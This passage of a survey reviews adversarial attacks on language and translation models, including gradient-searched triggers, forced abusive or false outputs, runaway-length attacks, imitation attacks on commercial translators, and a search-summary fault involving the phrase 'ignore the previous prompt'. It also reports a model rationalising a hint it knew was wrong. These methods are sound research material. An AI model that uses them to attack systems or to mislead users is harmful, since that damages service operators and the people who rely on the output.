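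They trained LSTM models on three sets of conversations: technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, recorded telephone calls (Switchboard) and film subtitles. They also wrote a list of 1,000 abusive or malicious replies, such as "shut up" and "i will kill you". To find an input that would trigger each reply, they started with a random input and went through it word by word. At each position, they used the gradient to shortlist 100 replacement words, tried them all and kept the best. They made up to 50 passes through the input. A second version of the search also required the input to be probable according to a language model.

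With greedy decoding, the Ubuntu and Switchboard models produced none of the sentences on the list. The subtitle models produced 3% to 7% of them, which is less surprising because films contain many insults. The low rates were probably not just a failure of the search, because the same method found inputs for up to 83% of the ordinary replies that the Ubuntu models were known to produce. But it missed at least 17% of those replies, so failing to find an input does not prove that none exists.

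But dialogue systems often draw words at random, so an abusive reply can appear even if it is never the model's first choice. He and Glass counted a hit if the average log probability the model gave to the words of the abusive reply was at least as high as for the words of real human replies. Under a stricter rule, every word had to reach that level. The table shows the share of the list that the search hit for models with an attention mechanism, which lets the part that writes the reply focus on particular input words.

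| Training conversations | Greedy decoding | Average word, any input | Average word, natural input | Every word, natural input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu support chats | 0% | 57.7% | 49.2% | 10.2% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 0% | 20.8% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Film subtitles | 6.6% | 73.5% | 60.8% | 9.8% |

These hits show that, for certain inputs, the model gives the words of an abusive reply a typical probability at least as high as that of words in real replies. On the Ubuntu test data, that probability was about 1 in 51 per word. A reply of four words and an end marker that just reaches this level has a probability of about 1 in 340 million. Some hits will have been far more probable, and there are many possible insults, but the experiment does not show that users would often see one.

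Some of the inputs were ordinary. A question about changing a password raised the probability of "what is your password", and a remark about not knowing how to "kill" something led to "i will kill you". People in Ubuntu chats often talk about killing processes, which means stopping programs. He and Glass suggest that the model had combined familiar phrases without learning when they are threatening, because it was trained only on examples of what to say, not what to avoid. More than 70% of the Ubuntu targets that passed the stricter rule appeared nowhere in the training text, so the model had not memorised them. There were limits to what the search could make the model say, as it found no successful input for any of 500 sequences of random common words.

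### Output that does not stop

If an attacker can keep the token that ends the text from winning, the model has to go on writing. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, did this with a loss much like the one in *Seq2Sick*, except that the end token takes the place of the original word:

loss = sum over positions t of max( −ε, logit of the end token at t − highest other logit at t )

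The attack uses the loss as a substitute for output length, which changes only in whole tokens and so has no useful gradient. Lowering the loss makes a different token the most likely one at every position, including the position where the output used to end. The attack then repeats the calculation on the longer output.

Wang and colleagues tested a German-to-English translator whose normal translations of 100 test sentences were each at most 75 tokens long. One three-token input produced 575 tokens of output. In another case, the attack turned a sentence about a weapon into a string of unrelated words, and the model wrote "names" over and over. Such loops are typical of the longest outputs, because once the model has written a word several times, those repetitions make it likely to write the word again.

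Random search also found long outputs, but rarely. Out of a million translations at each setting, 79 exceeded 100 tokens when the researchers randomly replaced 30% of the words, and only 3 did when they replaced all of them. The longest had 312 tokens and came from a six-token input. When the gradient search could set the embeddings freely, every attempt produced more than 500 tokens. It succeeded much less often with real words, so here too the main obstacle was finding embeddings that match real words.

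Later attacks needed smaller edits. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), an attack called NMTSloth changed a single character or token and increased the processing time of three public translation systems by 85% to 3,153% on an ordinary processor. Its inputs used more than 30 times as much battery as normal ones on a mobile device. These edits can pass the test that most keyword attacks fail, because the correct translation of a sentence usually stays the same length when one character changes.

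In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to large language models. They used a model's gradients to construct prompts that made its output roughly 2 to 13 times longer than normal and filled over 90% of the permitted length. These multiples depend heavily on the limit that the operator sets. If an attack fills 90% of the limit, a 13-fold increase means that a normal reply uses about 7% of it, while a twofold increase means that a normal reply uses 45%. A model with a twofold increase may therefore be just as easy to attack as one with a 13-fold increase.

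To lengthen the output of a model that draws its tokens at random, an attacker has to lower the probability of stopping at each step. If that probability is a constant 2%, the output averages 50 tokens, and if it falls to 0.2%, the average rises to 500. *Chatter Attack* (2026) adds a prefix to the user's text to make the output as long as possible, and defines this aim in terms of the stopping probability. It considers attackers with full access to the model and attackers who can send only a limited number of queries.

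## Attacks that add text to a prompt: meaningless strings and irrelevant sentences

An attacker can also add text to a request without changing the original words. This avoids the main weakness of the word-swap attacks, which often distorted the sentence they altered. Random tokens or an irrelevant remark after a question don't change the correct answer. A false statement about the subject is different because it gives the model a reason to answer wrongly.

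Some researchers compute text to add to the prompt so that the model produces an output they have chosen. This text is usually gibberish. Others add readable text that is irrelevant or mistaken and test whether the model's answer gets worse.

### How a search builds a string

In 2019, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings that would push a model towards the same output for any input from a dataset. Their search replaces tokens repeatedly:

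1. It fills the string with a neutral word such as "the", repeated to the chosen length, and puts the string in front of a batch of inputs.
2. It computes the loss for the chosen output and averages the gradient over the batch, separately for each token in the string.
3. It uses the HotFlip estimate to shortlist replacements for each position.
4. It runs the model on the shortlisted strings and keeps the few with the lowest loss.
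5. It repeats the process with new batches.

Averaging over many inputs makes the string universal, because a token that helps the attack on one input but hurts it equally on another doesn't improve the average.

Suppose the chosen output is "The museum opens at ten" and each of its five tokens has a probability of 0.1. The whole sentence then has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the replacements raise each token's probability to 0.6, the sentence's probability rises to about 1 in 13. Under greedy decoding, the model would now write the sentence every time, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step and a token with a probability above one half is always the most probable.

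The search does not reward grammar. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later project based on this work, says the strings are nonsensical because the search updates tokens separately, and mentions a method that generates all the tokens together.

### Shortcuts that the triggers exposed

Wallace and colleagues first tried their method on models that label texts. Adding three words lowered a sentiment model's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They excluded words that express a sentiment from the search.

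In language inference, adding one word to the start of the second sentence made models fail. Accuracy on pairs where the first sentence implied the second fell from about 90% to below 2%, for each of the five most effective words and all three models. Some of these words were negative, which can change a sentence's meaning, but one was a sports noun that shouldn't turn an implication into a contradiction. Most of the effective words had appeared unusually often in the training data with the label the attack was aiming for, so the models had learned to associate words with labels instead of comparing the two sentences.

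Wallace and colleagues next attacked a model that answers questions by copying a phrase from a paragraph. They inserted an answer of their own, such as "new york", into the paragraph and searched for surrounding words that would make the model choose it. For questions that begin with "where", the model gave exactly the inserted answer 46.7% of the time. Replacing it with "los angeles", without changing the surrounding words, raised the rate to 49.2%. When the researchers cut each question down to its first word, the model gave the inserted answer every time for "who", "when" and "where". Its choice depended largely on whether a phrase was of the right type and had the right words around it, and little on the rest of the question.

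The only text generator in the study was GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A string of six tokens led its smallest version to produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. The string contained the name of an ethnic group, but that name alone led to such statements in only 2% of samples. The search for the string aimed to make the model's output similar to 30 example sentences, because no single sentence would grammatically continue every possible input.

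### How far a short prefix can move the next token

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, asked a narrower question: how often can a few added tokens force the model's next token? They took passages from Wikipedia, put up to ten tokens in front of each and left the passage itself unchanged. With greedy decoding, a next token is reachable if some prefix gives it the highest logit. They call a model k-ε controllable on a set of passages and target tokens if

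share of targets that no prefix of at most k tokens can reach ≤ ε

They tested a Falcon model and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters each, and a Falcon model with 40 billion. With prefixes of up to ten tokens, they could reach the word that really came next in the passage at least 97% of the time (k = 10, ε = 0.03). For the 75 tokens that the model had considered most likely, the figure was at least 85%. Prefixes of four tokens or fewer turned some of the least likely tokens into the most likely ones.

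These figures are lower bounds, since a search can miss a prefix that exists. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 prefixes of ten tokens, far more than the 32,000 possible next tokens they would need to produce.

A prefix can make a model produce a particular token without exposing a fault, since a model should continue "The capital is" differently after "Kenya." than after "Peru." The results are more worrying when a single token decides the answer, as in a yes-or-no question, and the prefix is irrelevant to that answer.

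Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Lies*, offer a mathematical argument that an attacker can force any output. It concerns attention, which at each position computes a weighted average of values derived from the input tokens, with weights A_j that add up to 1. If an attacker could change every embedding into that of one token t, every value in the average would be V_t, and

output = sum over j of A_j × V_t = V_t × (sum over j of A_j) = V_t

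The weights no longer matter. The proof is correct, but it requires replacing the entire input and covers only one attention layer, so it doesn't show that a small change is enough. In an experiment, Yao and colleagues set the embeddings freely and made Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama, produce 99.86% of the tokens in its vocabulary. As with *Seq2Sick*, the attack is much easier with free embeddings than with real words.

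Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on what an attacker can do. If part of the input is fixed, the rest can change an attention layer's output only up to a bound that depends on the model's weights.

### Searching for the prompt and the output together

Several researchers have used similar searches to write the whole prompt instead of adding text to an existing question. Such a prompt has no original meaning to preserve, so the test that compares damage to the output with damage to the input does not apply. Like He and Glass in their work on dialogue models, these researchers want to learn whether any input leads to a given output.

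A developer who wants to check a model for faults may not know which output to look for. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, therefore search for a prompt x and an output o at the same time. They maximise

φ(x, o) + λ × log p(o given x)

The first part, φ, measures how well the pair fits a description, such as a French prompt with an English output. The second part rewards outputs that the model is likely to write, and λ sets the balance between the two.

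The search goes through the prompt and output one token at a time, ranks all possible replacements with an estimate, and then computes the exact score for the highest-ranked ones. Jones and colleagues average the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, whereas HotFlip uses only the gradient at the current token. They also compute exactly how likely an output token is to follow the text before it, which a gradient does not capture.

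They tested the method on GPT-2, in a version with 762 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. In one test, they tried to make the model write the name of each of the 100 US senators from a prompt that shared no tokens with the name. The average success rate over prompts of different lengths was 72% for GPT-2 and 58% for GPT-J. When prompts could contain only lower-case tokens, which excludes lists of other names, the rates were 55% and 41%.

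Some of the prompts were readable enough to show that the model's output was wrong. One about a senator from Oklahoma led GPT-2 to name John Cornyn, who represents Texas. Another about the governor of Florida produced Rick Scott, who had already left that office. These examples show that such errors can happen but not how common they are, because the search looked for prompts that would produce those names.

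Longer outputs were much harder to force. Every search method failed more often than it succeeded on three-token phrases from a collection of abusive comments. Some of these phrases may be impossible to obtain with greedy decoding. Among phrases for which at least one run found a prompt, the new method succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-2, compared with 29% for the best older method.

A search can also exploit errors in the program that scores its results. When Jones and colleagues used a neural network to rate outputs for toxicity, they got outputs that the network wrongly rated as toxic. They switched to a simpler score that adds up ratings of individual words.

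### Making a model state a chosen falsehood

Yao and colleagues tried to make models state specific falsehoods, such as "The founder of Apple is Barry Diller." They either replaced some tokens of an ordinary question or started from random tokens and built a prompt with no readable question. People judged whether the reply made the intended false claim.

| Starting point | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B |
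|---|---|---|
| A real question with some tokens replaced | 92.3% | 53.8% |
| Random tokens | 80.8% | 30.8% |

All four rates are whole multiples of one in 26, which suggests that the test used only 26 questions. With so few, a measured rate of 53.8% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The effect of length seems large enough to hold despite this uncertainty. Success on Llama 2 rose from 23% with prompts of 10 random tokens to 65% with prompts of 30.

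Few of the published examples keep the original question's meaning, although Yao and colleagues say that the edited questions do. The question about Apple gained the name "Barry", and one about the capital of France gained "UK", and the model answered "London". These additions supplied part of the wrong answer, as the keyword attacks on summaries did. The question about the winner of the 2020 US presidential election is a better example of an edit that keeps the meaning. It lost the word "who" and its question mark but remained easy to understand, and Vicuna named Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden.

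The experiment supports the claim that a search can make language models produce false statements. It doesn't show that the false answers people get from ordinary questions have the same cause, so it doesn't establish the researchers' broader conclusion that false statements by language models are another form of adversarial example.

### Which texts are easiest to force

*Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) has the most systematic comparison of target texts. They searched for 20-token prompts that would make four chat models write a particular text word for word. Each search ran for 1,000 rounds, with 256 replacements tried in each. The models then replied without random sampling. The table gives the success rates for three sets of 200 harmless texts.

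| Model | First sentences of Wikipedia articles | News headlines | First sentences of company emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

Toxic sentences were easier to force than any of these, so the models' safety training gave little protection against prompts of this kind.

The models were generally easier to force into producing texts from the sets they predicted better. But Cherepanova and Zou saw no clear trend among individual texts, and the sets may differ in other ways. The gibberish also included some words related to the target text. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", and one for a sentence about a genus of worms contained "genus", "family" and pieces of the worm's name.

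The search succeeded much less often when the target text was longer. For targets of up to 10 tokens, it succeeded 91% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and 71% on the Llama model of the same size. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% and 10%. If every token were equally hard to force and independent of the others, the results for short texts would imply success rates of roughly 79% and 42% at 25 tokens, so the number of tokens alone doesn't explain the drop. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the added string mostly influences the first few tokens of the reply, after which the model's own words become the main context. A 20-token string also gives the search few tokens to change when it has to control 25 tokens of output. Lengthening the string to 30 tokens raised the success rate on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67% for the smaller Llama.

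A failed attempt could still produce text close to the target. When the target was a sentence about an album by one Russian pop group, Vicuna wrote about an album of the same name but credited it to another band. The exact-match rate therefore understates how much the strings can influence a model's output.

The successful strings usually stopped working when they were changed slightly. Removing a single token reduced their success rate to below 20%, and removing the punctuation reduced it to below 3%.

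### Readable text that does not belong

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 different 20-token strings, so nobody will type a particular one by accident. Readable text that is irrelevant to the question is far more common and can reach the model without an attacker. People paste whole emails into a prompt to ask about one line, and many systems search the web or a company's files and add what they find to the user's question.

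The effect of irrelevant text is easiest to test on problems with a single correct answer. Suppose a baker sells 12 loaves at £3 each and her brother is 9 years old. She has taken £36, and a model that works the 9 into its answer has made a mistake. Failure is harder to define for open-ended requests. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) argues that the number of possible bad outputs is effectively unlimited, so researchers struggle to define a successful attack unless it aims for a particular target text.

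Tamber and colleagues therefore study models that score texts instead of writing them. Some choose which documents a search system returns. Others, called reward models, grade a language model's replies during its training. The researchers insert an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or the web into a relevant document or a good reply. The added sentence can only make the text less useful, so they count any rise in the text's score as a failure of the model.

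This rule is clear but strict. If added sentences changed the score only by tiny random amounts, about half of them would count as failures even though none had any practical effect. The size of the rise also matters, particularly whether it is enough to rank a worse document above a better one, because the wrong document could then end up in a text generator's prompt.

### Translation with corrupted hints

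In *Exposing the Cracks*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied how wrong material in the prompt affects the translation of sentences that contain idioms. Translating an idiom word for word is usually wrong, so a system can look up its meaning and give it to the model as a hint. The researchers compared correct hints with four kinds of corrupted hint, written by a Gemini model, in ten language pairs with 200 sentences each.

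Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored how well each translation conveyed the idiom, with 3 for perfectly, 2 for partly, 1 for not at all and 0 for saying the opposite. In three languages, its scores had correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 with those of human linguists, compared with 0.32 to 0.57 for the standard measure COMET.

The table shows average scores for models from the Qwen family. The examples are hints for a Finnish idiom that means "down the drain".

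| Hint | Example | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Correct meaning | down the drain | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct meaning, words out of order | drain the down | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Literal translation | to Kankkula's well | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Literal translation with one noun changed | to Kankkula's house | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
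| Opposite meaning | to good use | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Scrambled word order hardly mattered. The hint with a changed noun is the closest of the four to irrelevant text, and it lowered the models' scores by 0 to 0.6 points compared with no hint. Opposite meanings lowered scores more. Qwen3 with reasoning averaged 0.4, which means that more than half of its translations had the opposite meaning to the idiom.

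A more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, had the same problem. Its translations from Hindi, Japanese and French averaged about 2.1 without hints, 1.7 with the changed noun and 1.1 with the opposite meaning. Even the literal translation, which mostly did not hurt the Qwen models, lowered its score in all three languages. A likely reason is that Claude already knew many of the idioms, whereas the smaller models often translated them literally even without hints.

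Sun and colleagues also measured how often a translation included something from the hint that the same model's translation lacked without the hint. When the hints gave opposite meanings, this happened with Qwen2.5 7B for 64% to 74% of sentences in Hindi, Japanese and French. The true share is probably higher, because in a check of 200 translations, people found that 88% had used the hint, but the automatic judge found only about 76%.

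The reasoning model sometimes detected the contradiction. Given a French sentence about having goosebumps and a hint that the idiom meant "to feel indifferent", it identified the conflict with the real meaning in its reasoning but used the hint anyway, because the user had told it to. Sun and colleagues call this rationalising. But the prompt presented the hint as the idiom's meaning, and a human translator with the same instructions might also have followed it, though probably with a note to the client.

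The fall in quality after an opposite hint is weak evidence that the model overreacts to small changes, because the input contains a false statement about the exact point at issue. The effect of the changed noun is better evidence, because a house in Kankkula is an implausible meaning for the idiom. Both effects matter to anyone who runs such a system, since dictionaries and web pages contain errors and the search may return the wrong entry. False meanings for technical terms also lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 7B, from 1.5–2.3 to 0.7–1.3.

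### Does the same text work on another model?

Each string that Wallace and colleagues placed around a planted answer was built for one question-answering model. They then tested these strings on three other models. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the planted answer.

| Questions that begin with | Model used for the search | Same design, context-dependent embeddings | Same design, reads characters | Different design (QANet) |
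|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where | 46.7% | 5.9% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| When | 44.0% | 31.4% | 18.0% | 20.8% |
| Who | 48.3% | 4.2% | 15.4% | 21.9% |
| Why | 31.6% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 14.2% |

Most strings lost more than half of their effect on the new models, although the "why" string worked better on one of them than on the original. Removing some of its tokens raised its success rate on that new model to 72.9%. On the original model, removing any token weakened the strings, so part of each string was fitted to quirks of that model. Searching on two copies of the original model at once, each trained from a different random start, improved the results on the other models in seven of nine cases for "who", "when" and "where" questions.

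The string for GPT-2 carried over better to another model. The next larger version of GPT-2 produced explicitly racist text 58% of the time, compared with 63% for the version used in the search. But the two versions differ mainly in size. Jones and colleagues tested a larger change, from GPT-2 to GPT-3, using 100 three-token prompts that had led GPT-2 to write abusive phrases. GPT-3 began its output with the same token as GPT-2 for half of the prompts and produced something toxic for a fifth.

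The fragility that Cherepanova and Zou found may explain why the strings work so much less often on other models. Removing even one token usually stopped a string from working, and another model's tokenizer may split the string into different tokens. All the models in these searches date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such strings would work on a current model.

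Sun and colleagues did not fit their corrupted hints to a particular model, so the hints did not have to carry over from one model to another. The same kinds of hint harmed models from Qwen and Anthropic, and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The hints work because these models all rely on the information in the prompt, which is also what makes them useful. A developer can block a known string with a filter, but a plausible wrong definition is harder to filter because it looks much like a right one.

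## Tests and incidents on systems in public use

Most of the models in the experiments so far ran on the researchers' own computers, where nothing changed unless they changed it. Outsiders who use a public system see only its answers. The company can replace the model without notice and add filters around it, so someone who gets a strange output often can't tell which part of the system caused it or reproduce it the next day.

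### Copying a translator in order to attack it

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, got round the lack of gradients by building copies of commercial translators. They attacked the English-to-German services of Google, Bing and the translation company Systran in four steps:

1. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to each service and saved the German translations.
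2. They trained a Transformer on these pairs, so that it learned to imitate the service.
3. They used the copy's gradients to search for adversarial inputs, as in HotFlip, and ran the copy on the 50 most promising replacements at each position.
4. They entered the inputs that had fooled the copy into the real service.

The researchers estimated that the data for one copy could cost as little as $10. On a standard news test, all three copies scored within 0.6 BLEU of the originals. The thermometer example in the first section came from this study, and the altered sentence made Google's real translator produce a wrong translation.

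In the main test, the attack picked a word in the German translation of each of 200 sentences and tried to make the translation use the opposite word instead. It was not allowed to insert the English for the opposite word or any listed synonym, a restriction that the keyword attacks in *Seq2Sick* did not have. The attack changed 10% to 13% of the tokens in the sentences where it succeeded.

| Service | Worked on the copy | Of these, also worked on the real service | Share of all sentences |
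|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23% | 18% |

The last column, which multiplies the other two, gives the attacker's chance of success with a new sentence. Attacks built on a translator trained on public data carried over to Google only 8.8% of the time, so the copies helped. But Wallace and colleagues did not measure how much the edits changed the English meaning, so some of the reversed German words may have been correct translations of the altered sentences.

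A second test did the opposite, garbling as much of the input as possible without changing the translation. Of the inputs that worked on a copy of the service, 11% to 17.5% also worked on the real one. In one example, Google translated a line of near-gibberish containing "tobobombier the Land" as a threat to bomb the country. Such garbling could get an abusive message past a filter that checks only the English. It is less clear that the translator made a mistake, since users normally want it to recover the intended word from a bad misspelling.

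The strongest evidence of a fault comes from phrases that Wallace and colleagues added to the end of a sentence, because the original words stayed intact. Adding the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times made Systran's translations almost unrelated to those it gave without the addition, with a BLEU score of 5.46 between the two. Adding seven random word pieces instead gave a score of about 60. A sentence about the quality of machine translation became one about manuscripts returning to the foreground. Another phrase made Bing leave out both the phrase and whatever followed it in 76 of 100 test inputs. One of these translations left out a sentence about a secret code, and a German reader would not have known it was missing.

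The attacks worked in April 2020, and Wallace and colleagues reported them to the three companies. The researchers do not say whether any company fixed the faults, and none of the later studies discussed here retested the same inputs. According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, Google moved its translator to its Gemini language models in late 2025. The 2020 results for Google are therefore a poor guide to the current service.

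### One query per text

A substitute model also reduces how many queries an attacker must send to the target. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, report success rates of up to 50.81% with one query per text. That figure comes from GPT-4.1 choosing sentiment labels for film reviews, so it measures changed labels, not faults in generated text. The highest rate for GPT-4o was 40.8%, on a set of Twitter messages labelled by emotion. The study lists Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3 as further targets but gives no results for them.

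Before the single query, the attacker sends 50 texts to the target and records its labels. A program sorts the texts, together with their labels, into three groups and trains a small model to predict the group. The attack then replaces words with synonyms until the small model's prediction changes or the text's similarity to the original falls to 0.94. The attacker then uses the single query to try the result on the target.

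An attack succeeds in this study if it changes the label. The film reviews have five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive", so a move from "negative" to "very negative" counts as much as a complete reversal. The success rate on GPT-4.1 rose to 80.7% when each text got five attempts and only one had to work.

In the only test with generated text, the Google, Alibaba and Baidu services translated English into French and Chinese. The table shows how much of its chrF score each translation lost after one query, and how similar the altered English was to the original.

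| Service | Loss, into French | Similarity, into French | Loss, into Chinese | Similarity, into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 22% | 0.88 | 41% | 0.87 |
| Alibaba | 42% | 0.88 | 56% | 0.87 |
| Baidu | 40% | 0.88 | 57% | 0.87 |

Similarity and loss add up to between 1.10 and 1.44, above the threshold of 1 in the test of Michel and colleagues. That test needs comparable measures for the source text and the translation, but Wang and colleagues used sentence embeddings for the English and chrF for the translations. A different but equally good wording lowers chrF, so the sum can exceed 1 even if every new translation is correct. The wording of the services' translations changed a lot, but the results don't show how many of the changes were errors.

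### Gibberish that translates into English

Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2023), in *Translate your gibberish*, attacked DeepL, Google and the Russian company Yandex without a substitute model. They looked for seven-letter strings in the Russian alphabet that were not words but that the services would translate into normal English. Their search tried to make this score as low as possible:

score = perplexity of the translation − perplexity of the Russian string

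GPT-2 was used to calculate the perplexity of each string and of its translation. It gives strange text a high perplexity, so the best-scoring string looks like gibberish but has an ordinary translation. A large penalty ruled out translations that were very short or contained symbols. The search program drew 50 strings at a time, kept the five with the best scores and made similar strings more likely in the next draw. It used 1,000 translations per service, although there are about 43 billion possible strings.

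DeepL translated one string as "Quickly" and another as "READ MORE", and Yandex translated one as "hello". Google translated 11 of its 33 best strings as "Kommersant", the name of a Russian newspaper. All 11 begin with the hard sign, ъ, which is the newspaper's emblem and does not begin ordinary Russian words. Google's translator had probably learned to associate the letter with the newspaper.

A string with no meaning has no correct translation, so a sensible translator would leave it unchanged or spell it out in Latin letters. DeepL and Yandex often did this, returning non-words such as "gzcjcj" for 20 of DeepL's 33 best strings and 17 of Yandex's. Some of the apparent failures may be reasonable guesses. For example, DeepL translated "быншийя" as "former", and the string is two letters away from "бывший", which is Russian for "former".

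Chertkov and colleagues then searched for combinations of seven strings. DeepL translated one of them as "Greetings from the Greetings Department of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs". The researchers chose the published phrases by hand, three for each service, so these examples do not show how often gibberish produces a fluent sentence. With longer combinations, DeepL also failed to translate its own English output back into Russian. It reduced one passage to a few words about professional management and returned nothing for another. This failure is more worrying than the translated gibberish because a user might well enter readable English, but the paper shows only four cases.

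Some of the Google results were already out of date when the paper appeared. The researchers had found the strings with an older browser version that loaded an older translator, and not all of them worked in newer browsers. The DeepL and Yandex results still worked at that time.

Wang and colleagues later compared their own method with the same search method, using different strings. The search needed 35 to 57 queries per text and lowered chrF by 19% for Google's French translations and up to 68% for Baidu's Chinese ones. Their own method lowered chrF less on Baidu, even with five queries. But the search's altered English had a similarity of only about 0.7 to the original, so the changed source text probably accounts for much of the loss.

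### The prophecies in Google Translate

Ordinary users of Google Translate found the best-known case of gibberish turning into fluent text. In July 2018, the technology site Motherboard reported that typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori into English produced a warning that began "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and went on to mention the end times and the return of Jesus. Repetitions of "ag", translated from Somali, produced references to the "sons of Gershon" and to cubits, an ancient unit of length.

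Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* that users of a Reddit forum for odd translations had noticed the pattern in the preceding weeks. The Christian Post got the same text by typing "dog" 19 times, and The Next Web's *Google Translate glitch predicts the second coming of Christ* (2018) included a video of the result. Navlakha (2018) found that 16 repetitions of "dog", which isn't a Maori word, gave a shorter message without the part about Jesus, and that the message grew as she added more.

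The reporting offered several explanations, with very different support:

- Some Reddit users suspected that the text came from private emails or messages. Google denied this and said that its translator had no access to them.
- Pranksters could have misused the button for suggesting better translations, or an employee could have planted the text. Alexander Rush, who researched translation at Harvard, thought that Google's quality filters would probably have caught this.
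- Rush thought it more likely that the neural network was responsible. Its training rewards output that resembles human language, so when the input is unlike anything it has seen, the result may be fluent but unconnected to the input.
- Sean Colbath, a translation researcher at BBN Technologies, added a reason for the religious content. Few translated texts exist in Maori, Hawaiian or Somali, and the Bible is one of them, so Google may have trained its system on it.

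Google confirmed only part of this. Its spokesman said that nonsense input had produced nonsense output, which is compatible with Rush's account but doesn't explain the mechanism. He declined to say whether the training data included religious texts. Several Somali results resemble particular Old Testament verses, including one in Exodus that mentions a hundred cubits, which makes Colbath's suggestion of a biblical source plausible. However, such a source would not explain the mention of the Doomsday Clock, a modern symbol.

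After Motherboard sent Google one of the messages, the translation of that message disappeared from the service. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had repaired the underlying fault or only blocked that input.

### Words that a search engine took as commands

A fault in Google Search in May 2026 was also publicly documented but not explained. A search for the word "disregard" normally returned a dictionary definition, but Android Authority found that the AI-written summary at the top of the page instead replied that it would ignore the previous prompt and start fresh. "Remember", "finished" and "forget" also caused trouble. Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) reports that several Engadget staff reproduced the fault, though not on every attempt. In a private browser window, the same search gave a definition the first time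 and failed the second.

Google told Engadget that the summaries were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and promised a fix. Within a week, Shrivastava's *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words* described the "disregard" fault as patched. The explanation for this fault is better supported than the one for the prophecies because it came from Google. But Google did not say why the system sometimes handled the same word correctly.

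Nobody had altered these searches or tried to trick the system. In a prompt injection, by contrast, someone places instructions in a text and the model follows them instead of processing the text. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reports that this sometimes happened with Google Translate's new Advanced mode. Prompt injection and a misread typing error can both produce unrelated output, but they need different fixes, because an injected instruction is read correctly but should not be followed, while a swapped letter makes the model treat two versions of the same request differently.

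### What a reported failure can prove

A screenshot of a failure is good evidence that it happened if other people can reproduce the output. Screenshots can't be used to estimate how often the service fails, because people share the strangest outputs and nobody outside the company knows how many similar inputs the service handled correctly. They also don't show the cause, since a rare token, a faulty filter or an odd training text could each produce the same output.

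Many reports also lack the comparison needed to show that a small change in the input caused the error. In 2017, Facebook's translator turned an Arabic post meaning "good morning" into "attack them", and police arrested the man who had written it. In 2019, Google drew criticism for translating "sad" as "happy" in a sentence about Hong Kong becoming part of China. Wallace and colleagues cite both cases to show why translation errors matter. Both were serious errors on ordinary sentences, but neither shows that the translator was sensitive to wording, because neither includes a slightly different version that it translated correctly. News stories rarely include such a comparison, while the study of patients' messages had them for every message.

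Google's search summaries now sometimes point out when a query is gibberish. *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes one that suggests the user's message "might have been a typo or random keyboard input".

None of these reports from 2025 and 2026 describes an ordinary typing error that led to a harmful answer. This is only weak evidence that such errors are harmless, because people are more likely to notice and share a bizarre reply than a plausible wrong answer. Someone who gets bad medical advice after misspelling a word will rarely ask again with the correct spelling, so they won't learn that the misspelling made the difference.

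## Where an edit takes hold: characters, tokens and internal representations

Researchers who have a model's files can trace the effect of a changed letter through the tokenizer and then through the layers of the network. A misspelling usually changes the tokens, which partly explains why it makes the output worse. Misspelling can't explain why a model answers two fluent, correctly spelt versions of the same question differently, so some researchers have looked for the cause deeper in the network.

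### How one letter changes the tokens

In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025), the tokenizer keeps "young" as one token but splits the misspelling "youneg" into "you" and "neg".

Byte-pair encoding produces such splits because it always makes its learned joins in the same order. The table uses an invented list of six joins that gives the same result.

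| Join | "young" | "youneg" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | y, o, u, n, g | y, o, u, n, e, g |
| y + o | yo, u, n, g | yo, u, n, e, g |
| yo + u | you, n, g | you, n, e, g |
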